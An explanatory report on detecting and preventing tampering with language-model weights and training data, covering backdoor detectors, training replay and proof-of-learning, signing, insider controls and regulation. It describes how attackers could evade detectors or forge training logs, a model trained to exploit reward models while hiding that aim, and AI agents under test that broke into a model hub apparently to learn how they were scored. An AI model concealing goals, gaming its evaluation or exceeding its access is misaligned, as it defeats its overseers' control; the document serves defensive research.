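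Zeng and colleagues tested this detector on 66 checkpoints that they had not used to fit it. It flagged 32 of the 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%), without needing a clean original for comparison. With only 31 clean checkpoints, the true false alarm rate could be anywhere between about 3% and 25%. The edited checkpoints were all variants of three base models, so the detector had been fitted on close relatives of the test cases. Zeng and colleagues also point out that they tested it only on their own kind of edit. An attacker who knew the five measurements could put the edit in another layer or try to keep the altered neurons within the normal range.

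### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose the detector works exactly this well everywhere, and that one public checkpoint in 10,000 has such an edit. The second number is an assumption, since nobody knows the true share. The probability that a flagged checkpoint is really altered follows from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{altered}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of altered checkpoints, $s$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate. With $\pi=0.0001$, $s=0.914$ and $f=0.097$, the probability that a flagged checkpoint is altered is about 0.00094, or one in 1,060. If one of 10,000 checkpoints were altered, the detector would probably flag it along with about 970 clean ones.

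For half of its flags to be correct at this base rate, the detector would need a false alarm rate of about one in 11,000. To show that it had achieved this, the researchers would have to run it on about 33,000 clean checkpoints without a false alarm. GPT-6 Astra's audits look better, with about one in 134 flags correct, but that figure is based on a single false alarm among 103 clean checkpoints.

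A model hub that rejected every flagged upload would therefore mostly block honest users. It could still use the detector to choose which checkpoints to examine more closely. How much work that takes depends on what the detector reports. Microsoft's scanner outputs a suspected trigger, which someone can test within minutes. A strange neuron is harder to judge, because the investigator has to work out which input would activate it.

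The detector is more informative when there is already reason for suspicion. If a developer learns that an intruder had access to its storage, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the intruder edited a particular checkpoint, a flag on that checkpoint raises the probability to about 51%. A second test would help further if its errors are different. Two detectors that both look for unusually long vectors may well wrongly flag the same harmless models.

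### With a clean original

If a model's weights should be identical to a trusted copy, comparing the two shows whether the weights have been altered. Legitimate fine-tuning also changes the weights, so after it the developer has to find out what the changes do.

Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study by Minder and colleagues (2025) in which an agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent used the differences to work out what the fine-tuning had been about, and was much more accurate than agents that could only question the model. This method could expose a hidden addition. For example, differences related to politics in a model ordered for customer service would be a reason to investigate. The method works because fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a small and fairly readable part of the model's activations. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviour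 which emerges from more varied training may be harder to read.

Comparing answers to ordinary questions is less promising. Lamerton and Roger penalised their models during training for departing from the original on everyday conversations. After training, the three loyal models had an average KL divergence from the original of at most 0.0043 on such conversations, so on average less than 5% of the probability had moved between tokens. Honest fine-tuning could easily cause a change that large.

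The original used for comparison also has to be closely related to the model being audited. In the audit by Treutlein and colleagues, all three saboteur models scored visibly worse than the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Petri would have detected them without a human if it had used that version for comparison. But the two harmless models also scored worse, because their extra training had made them somewhat erratic, so an auditor who compared each model only with the released version would have had reason to suspect all five.

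### With the training data

The best-known auditing exercise suggests that access to the training data can help auditors more than anything else. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit known flaws in reward models and not to reveal this aim. Four teams who did not know the aim then investigated the model, and three found it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

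One failure is weak evidence, because if one of the four teams had failed for an unrelated reason, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without data. But data should help, since an auditor who questions a model has to guess a subject first, whereas an auditor with the training data can see what the model learned about. In Lamerton and Roger's work, for example, the poisoned conversations contained the name of the politician, which the auditor needed, and automatic screening picked out some of those conversations.

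If the data is missing, the model can sometimes generate a substitute. One of the *AuditBench* behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this in ordinary chat. When a tool made the models write the user's messages, many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it. Microsoft's scanner uses the same effect to recover triggers. Making models continue plain text led the agent to the hidden behaviour in 86.6% of runs when the models had learned from documents and had only simple training against confession. It helped far less with models that had learned from sample conversations, and the gain largely disappeared when training had also penalised confessions.

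An auditor who has the training data itself does not need to extract it from the model, which may have learned not to reproduce it. The auditor can search the data for unusual phrases or out-of-place subjects, then test those on the model. This narrows the search from all possible triggers to a finite collection of text. However, the data must be what the developer really used, and an attacker who edited the weights directly would have left no trace in it.

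## Protecting and verifying the training record

An attacker who changes a dataset, a checkpoint or the training code may also change the records that an auditor would rely on. A developer can use cryptography to make such changes detectable, check the records by repeating parts of the training, and limit who can make changes.

### Hashes and signatures

The hash of a file, the short fingerprint mentioned earlier, is good evidence because nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. To sign a checkpoint with weights $\theta$, the developer combines its hash with a secret key:

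$$\sigma=\operatorname{Sign}_{\text{secret key}}\big(H(\theta)\big)$$

Anyone with the matching public key can then check $\sigma$ against the file. Banerjee and Aarne think the most promising defence against someone replacing a model's weights is to sign checkpoints and verify them at every stage of development.

A valid signature proves that a file hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that the model was sound at that point. If poisoned text planted a backdoor during pretraining, or an insider edited the weights before signing, the developer will sign the compromised model. An intruder who steals the signing key can also create a valid signature for an altered model.

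Every legitimate change, such as fine-tuning or compression, produces a new file with a new hash. The developer therefore needs a chain of signed records, each listing the input file, the change and the output file. Banerjee and Aarne also want developers to check periodically that the model on their servers matches the approved one, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. Without such a channel, an attacker who controls a server could make it report the right hash while it runs different weights.

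The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025. The tool lists the hash of every file in a release and signs the list, so the signature also covers settings and the files that define how text is split into tokens. Nvidia began signing the models in its catalogue that year.

A signature is most useful when the place that stores a model can't be trusted. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the largest public model hub. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. That gave them no obvious reason to alter hosted models, but it doesn't rule out that they did. An intruder who can write to a hub can replace both a model and the hash displayed beside it,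 but can't produce the publisher's signature without the key, which the publisher should keep elsewhere. If a model is unsigned, a user could compare the hosted file with a copy downloaded before the break-in.

### Repeating part of a run

The weights are supposed to change at every step of training, so a developer has no fixed reference to compare them with. The developer can still record a hash of each new state and use it later to prove that nobody has altered the saved states. But a hash can't show whether a state followed correctly from the one before it, and someone has to repeat the step to check that.

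*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists the contents of a complete saved state of a training run as the weights, the running averages that the training program carries from step to step, the state of the random number generator, and the current positions in the schedule of step sizes and in the data. For a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each with two running averages at four bytes each, a complete state takes up about 10 terabytes. Saving it at each of 100,000 steps would take an exabyte, or a million terabytes. Saving it every 1,000 steps would take one petabyte, or a thousand terabytes, and hashes of all 100,000 states would take only about 3 megabytes. A practical record therefore stores a hash of the state at every step and the complete state at only a few steps.

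Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned such records into a formal procedure. The trainer logs the weights every $g$ steps, the examples in each batch, hashes of those examples and the settings. The verifier picks a checkpoint $\theta_t$, repeats the next $g$ steps and accepts the result if it is close enough to the logged one:

$$\lVert\theta'_{t+g}-\theta_{t+g}\rVert\le\delta$$

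The tolerance $\delta$ is necessary because a repeated run never matches exactly on ordinary hardware. Jia and colleagues measured the mismatch on a scale where 1 is the distance between two models trained independently. For a small image classifier, the mismatch was 0.001 after one repeated step, but about 0.96 when they repeated the whole run of 78,000 steps with the same data and starting weights. A setting that makes operations repeatable reduced this to 0.57, but it slowed the training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. The mismatch was much smaller over short intervals, and checkpoints saved once per pass through the data, which many developers keep anyway, were close enough together for a useful comparison.

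The procedure was meant mainly to settle who owns a model, by showing that the claimant had trained it. Its security rested on the claim that faking a log takes at least as much computation as honest training. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues published ways to fake a log with less computation, but Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that these worked only if the verifier chose long intervals and a generous tolerance. They then built their own attacks, which worked across different settings and took a fraction of the computation that the earlier attacks needed.

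Fang and colleagues traced the weakness partly to the tolerance, $\delta$. Nobody has a precise model of hardware noise, so nobody can choose a $\delta$ that accepts all honest steps and rejects all false ones. Another problem is that the original procedure saves computation by repeating only the largest updates in each pass through the data, and an attacker who knows this can steer the verifier towards updates that will pass. Fang and colleagues concluded that no provably robust version is possible without a better understanding of how training works. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists both scale and resistance to false proofs as unsolved.

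Unlike someone faking ownership of a model, a saboteur inside a company has an honest run to hide in and doesn't need to save computing power, so he gains little from a method of faking an entire log with less computation. He does benefit greatly from the verifier's tolerance for differences in the weights. If he replaces 0.001% of the weights, roughly the size of the Lazarus edit, with other numbers of the same typical size, the full set of weights, treated as a vector, changes by only about 0.4% of its length. That may be less than the difference the verifier has to allow for. She could compare each neuron separately, or remove the need for a tolerance.

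### Rounding differences between chips

Computers store most weights with limited precision and round after nearly every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the total. If a machine keeps three significant digits, $1000+4$ rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets $1000+8$, which rounds to 1010. A graphics chip splits long sums among thousands of small units, and the way it splits them varies from chip to chip.

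A single difference is tiny, but it affects every later step of training. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that models trained on two types of chip can be equally accurate overall but give very different individual answers. A program's "deterministic" setting makes results repeatable on one machine, but not across different kinds of machine.

*Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a library that performs the common operations of machine learning in a fixed order on every chip. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) used it to train a language model with 1.6 billion weights at Gensyn, the company that develops RepOps. They also had to deal with other differences between chips that can change the results. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice, and some treat extremely small numbers as zero. Each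 manufacturer's random number generator also produces a different sequence from the same seed, so the researchers replaced these generators with one that calculates each random number from the seed and that number's position in the sequence.

The order of the training data needed the same care, because ordinary software distributes batches differently when the number of chips changes. Donaghy and colleagues fixed one sequence for the whole run, regardless of the machines used. They published the data, the code and a checkpoint every 100 steps, so an outsider can repeat a step on a single graphics card or an Apple computer and should get identical bits. No single outsider could repeat the whole run, so the researchers want many volunteers to certify individual steps.

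With exact agreement, the tolerance can be zero, so a single altered weight fails the check. However, RepOps runs core operations several times slower than normal. A developer might accept that for a small model built mainly to be checked, but probably not for a frontier run that already takes months. Exact repetition on one known type of chip adds much less overhead. Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and reported an overhead of 9% to 13% for repeatable operations. An auditor would then need the same chips as the developer, which is easy for a team inside the company but expensive for anyone outside it.

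### How many steps to repeat

If someone altered $k$ of the $N$ steps in a run and an auditor repeats $m$ of them, chosen at random, she catches at least one altered step with probability

$$P=1-\frac{\binom{N-k}{m}}{\binom{N}{m}}\approx 1-\Big(1-\frac{k}{N}\Big)^{m}$$

Xia and colleagues give an example with 200 steps, of which the auditor repeats ten. The exact chance is 5.00% if one step was altered, 22.83% for five and 40.85% for ten. In a longer run of 100,000 steps, the numbers look like this:

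| Altered steps | Chance of catching one by repeating 1% of the run | Share of the run to repeat for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 95% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 53% |
| 50 | 39% | 5.8% |
| 250 | 92% | 1.2% |

A single altered step is hard to catch because the chance of finding it equals the share of the run that the auditor repeats. Every later step still passes because it follows correctly from a state that was already wrong. An attacker could realistically need to alter only four steps, since four completely poisoned batches were enough to plant the language-switching backdoor in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. If the attacker instead adds one undeclared document to each of 250 batches, a random check will probably include one of them, but each alteration is much smaller and could fall within the tolerance. Sampling therefore works best together with exact repetition.

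The auditor must choose which steps to check after the developer has sealed the log, or an insider could alter only the steps she won't check. She also has to start from a complete saved state. If the developer saved one every 100 steps, she would have to repeat about 50 steps on average to reach a randomly chosen one. Repeating ten whole intervals instead avoids these extra steps and takes 1% of the run's compute. But four altered steps in a row would probably lie within a single interval, so the chance of catching them falls from 3.9% with individually chosen steps to about 1%.

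Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by first checking steps where the loss or update size was unusual, while still drawing some steps at random. In fine-tuning runs of 200 steps, this suspicious group contained 9 of 15 steps with an altered step size but only 1 of 15 updates the trainer had secretly skipped. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, the method shortened the audit by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered step sizes and lengthened it by 38% when skipped updates stayed out of the suspicious group. The researchers set the size of each audit using knowledge of the attack that a real auditor wouldn't have. An attacker who controls the log can also report smoother figures, but is caught if the auditor happens to repeat one of those steps.

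*PoTS* (Proof-of-Training-Steps; Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) avoids the sampling problem by having an auditor check each step as soon as the trainer finishes it. The auditor starts from the same weights, runs the declared batch through the model and recalculates only the update for the last layer or layers. In a single step, that update doesn't depend on whether the earlier layers also change, so an honest trainer's result should match the auditor's except for rounding. The auditor skips most of the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight. A full training step takes about three times as long as running the batch through the model, so the paper's best result, a check three times faster than training, is close to the largest speedup this shortcut can give.

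They tested the method on the fine-tuning of four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. For three of the models, checking only the last layer revealed batches in which 10% of the examples were secretly poisoned. For Llama 3.2, the poisoned share had to reach 50% before this check detected it, though including a few more layers helped. The method also detected trainers who ran up to three extra poisoned steps and reported only one.

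The check is a fairly expensive way to catch fairly crude attacks. Checking every step adds at least a third to the computing bill. A poisoned share of 10% is far more than an attacker seems to need, since the 250 documents in Souly's experiment made up a tiny fraction of a percent of the data. The check assumes identical hardware, and it doesn't suit LoRA, which leaves the last layer unchanged. This kind of insider check makes more sense for a short, sensitive fine-tuning run than for pretraining.

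### Whether the declared data was used

Repeating steps is expensive, so Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for cheaper signs that a model had learned from the data its developer declared. They used the fact that a model does slightly better on text it has just seen. For an example $d$ they calculated

$$M(d,\theta)=\bar L_{\text{held out}}(\theta)-L(d,\theta)$$

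which is the average loss on text kept out of training minus the loss on $d$. The value jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trained on $d$ and then slowly declines. If a log contains invented checkpoints, or two runs joined together, the jumps are missing or in the wrong place.

They also stopped the developer from choosing a convenient order for the data or convenient starting weights. Both come from a random seed calculated from the data itself:

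$$s=H\big(H(d_1)\,\Vert\,H(d_2)\,\Vert\dots\Vert\,H(d_n)\,\Vert\,r\big)$$

Here $\Vert$ joins the pieces and $r$ is a short random number that lets the developer try several runs. Changing one character in one document changes $s$ and therefore the order of all the training data. Setting the order this way would block the data-ordering attacks of Shumailov and colleagues, as long as someone checks that the run followed it.

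Checking 1% of the examples took about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. In experiments with GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million weights, the test detected when a developer had skipped part of the declared data. It could not detect extra data, because the verifier can only test examples she knows about. When the researchers secretly added 5% program code to one section of the run, the weights moved noticeably further than in other sections, and repeating that section confirmed the change.

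Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest addition in a few places and therefore can't yet detect an inserted backdoor. It also can't handle reinforcement learning, because the model produces its training text during the run, so nobody can declare it in advance. This gap is growing because developers now rely on reinforcement learning much more than in 2023.

Even perfect verification can't catch poison in the declared dataset, because an honest repetition of the run reproduces the backdoor exactly and the audit passes. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude this case from what their system should catch. Verification still helps indirectly, by giving investigators a trustworthy record of the training data when they search for suspicious phrases or trace a flaw to its source.

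All these methods require the verifier to see the data, the weights and the code, which a company would rarely show to outsiders. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer that both sides trust. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. The trainer publishes fingerprints of the data, the starting weights and the settings, then a proof that links them to the finished model. These proofs take so much computing to generate that researchers have mostly applied them to fine-tuning.

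### Storage, approval and staff

Preventing an alteration is usually easier than finding it afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once storage, which lets a program add a dataset, log or checkpoint but never change one. They also recommend keeping further copies in distant places, recalculating the hashes at intervals, and logging every filter and conversion applied to the data, along with the web address and date of each collected page. Write-once storage preserves any poisoned data too, but it stops an attacker from removing the evidence. It also makes it harder for a company to delete material it later has to remove, such as personal data.

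They recommend requiring more than one person to approve changes to datasets and the release of a model. An attacker then needs an accomplice or has to deceive a colleague. How well this works depends on how carefully the second person reviews the change. If a laboratory accepts 2,000 changes a day to its code and data, and each takes a colleague ten minutes to review, the reviews take 333 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 42 people. It seems more sensible to reserve the rule for a small number of critical actions, such as writing to a final checkpoint, changing a data filter or using the signing key. The rule is also weak against an executive who can dismiss the person whose approval he needs.

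Separation of duties means that nobody controls both an action and the check on it. If one account can both write and sign a checkpoint, the signature proves little. An audit is similarly weak if the team that trains the model chooses which steps the auditor will repeat. The dispute over what the ByteDance intern had done shows how useful an independent log would be, though no published account describes what logs the company had.

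Data filters need protection too, because an attacker who knows how they work can write text that passes. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the work so that no single team understands the whole system. For instance, one team could look for spam and another for hidden messages. They concede that this slows the work and could lead to worse filters. It also gives a lot of power to the few people who know the whole system. A simpler precaution is to occasionally plant known malicious examples in the incoming data. If the filters let them through, someone may have tampered with the filters.

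An insider programme adds checks on people, such as vetting before they get sensitive access, monitoring for unusual behaviour and a safe way for colleagues to report concerns. Banerjee and Aarne advise developers to strengthen these programmes, but warn that many of the controls reduce productivity enough to discourage companies from adopting them. Researchers change code and data all day, so a delay of a few hours at each change would seriously slow a company that is racing its competitors. Automatic controls, such as hashing and logging, are therefore more likely to last than those that make people wait.

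### Official guidance and the law

The best-known security framework for frontier models is the RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), which focuses on theft. It defines five security levels, from protection against amateurs to protection against top-priority operations by the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force has since been working out what the fifth level would require in practice.

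Many defences against theft also make tampering harder, since thieves and saboteurs both need access to the weights, but some help very little. For example, limiting how much data can leave the building slows a thief, who has to copy the entire model, or about 16 gigabytes for 8 billion weights. A saboteur doesn't need to take any data out, and the Lazarus edit to a model of that size changes only about 86,000 weights, or 170 kilobytes. A company could therefore be well protected against theft and still be unable to show that its weights are unaltered.

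US government guidance covers integrity more directly, though it is voluntary. NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) advises developers to confirm the integrity of training and fine-tuning data before using it. In May 2025 the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and several partners published *AI Data Security*, which recommends tracking where data came from, verifying it with hashes and signing each authorised revision. These are sound precautions for stored files, but a developer can't use them to check what happened between two checkpoints.

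The laboratories' own frameworks have also concentrated on theft. When Anthropic introduced stricter security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing data as ways to prevent theft of the weights. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework based its security recommendations on RAND's levels.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't prescribe any particular protection, so a company can comply by describing modest ones. The European Union's AI Act lists data poisoning and model poisoning among the attacks that high-risk systems must be able to withstand, once its duties for those systems take effect. For the most capable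 general-purpose models, it sets a vaguer requirement of adequate cybersecurity.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND report, compares four ways the United States could raise security standards. It examines seven existing security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and draws on interviews with experts from government and industry.

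| Approach | Who would have to comply | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by the government | All developers of high-risk general-purpose models | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers who want to sell to the government | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Companies that choose to join | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Nobody | Low | None |

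These ratings are judgements, and they concern security in general. Mitch and colleagues say the choice of approach depends mainly on how dangerous frontier AI is likely to become and how far market pressure will make companies protect it. They think only the first approach would set requirements strong enough to stop a hostile state, and it would need a new law.

Under that approach, government teams would test developers' systems by trying to break into them. A test for theft would end when the team had copied the weights. To test integrity, the team could alter a checkpoint or a data filter and see how long the developer took to notice. Banerjee and Aarne similarly propose that teams from the intelligence agencies attack the infrastructure and that private security companies try to poison a frontier model.
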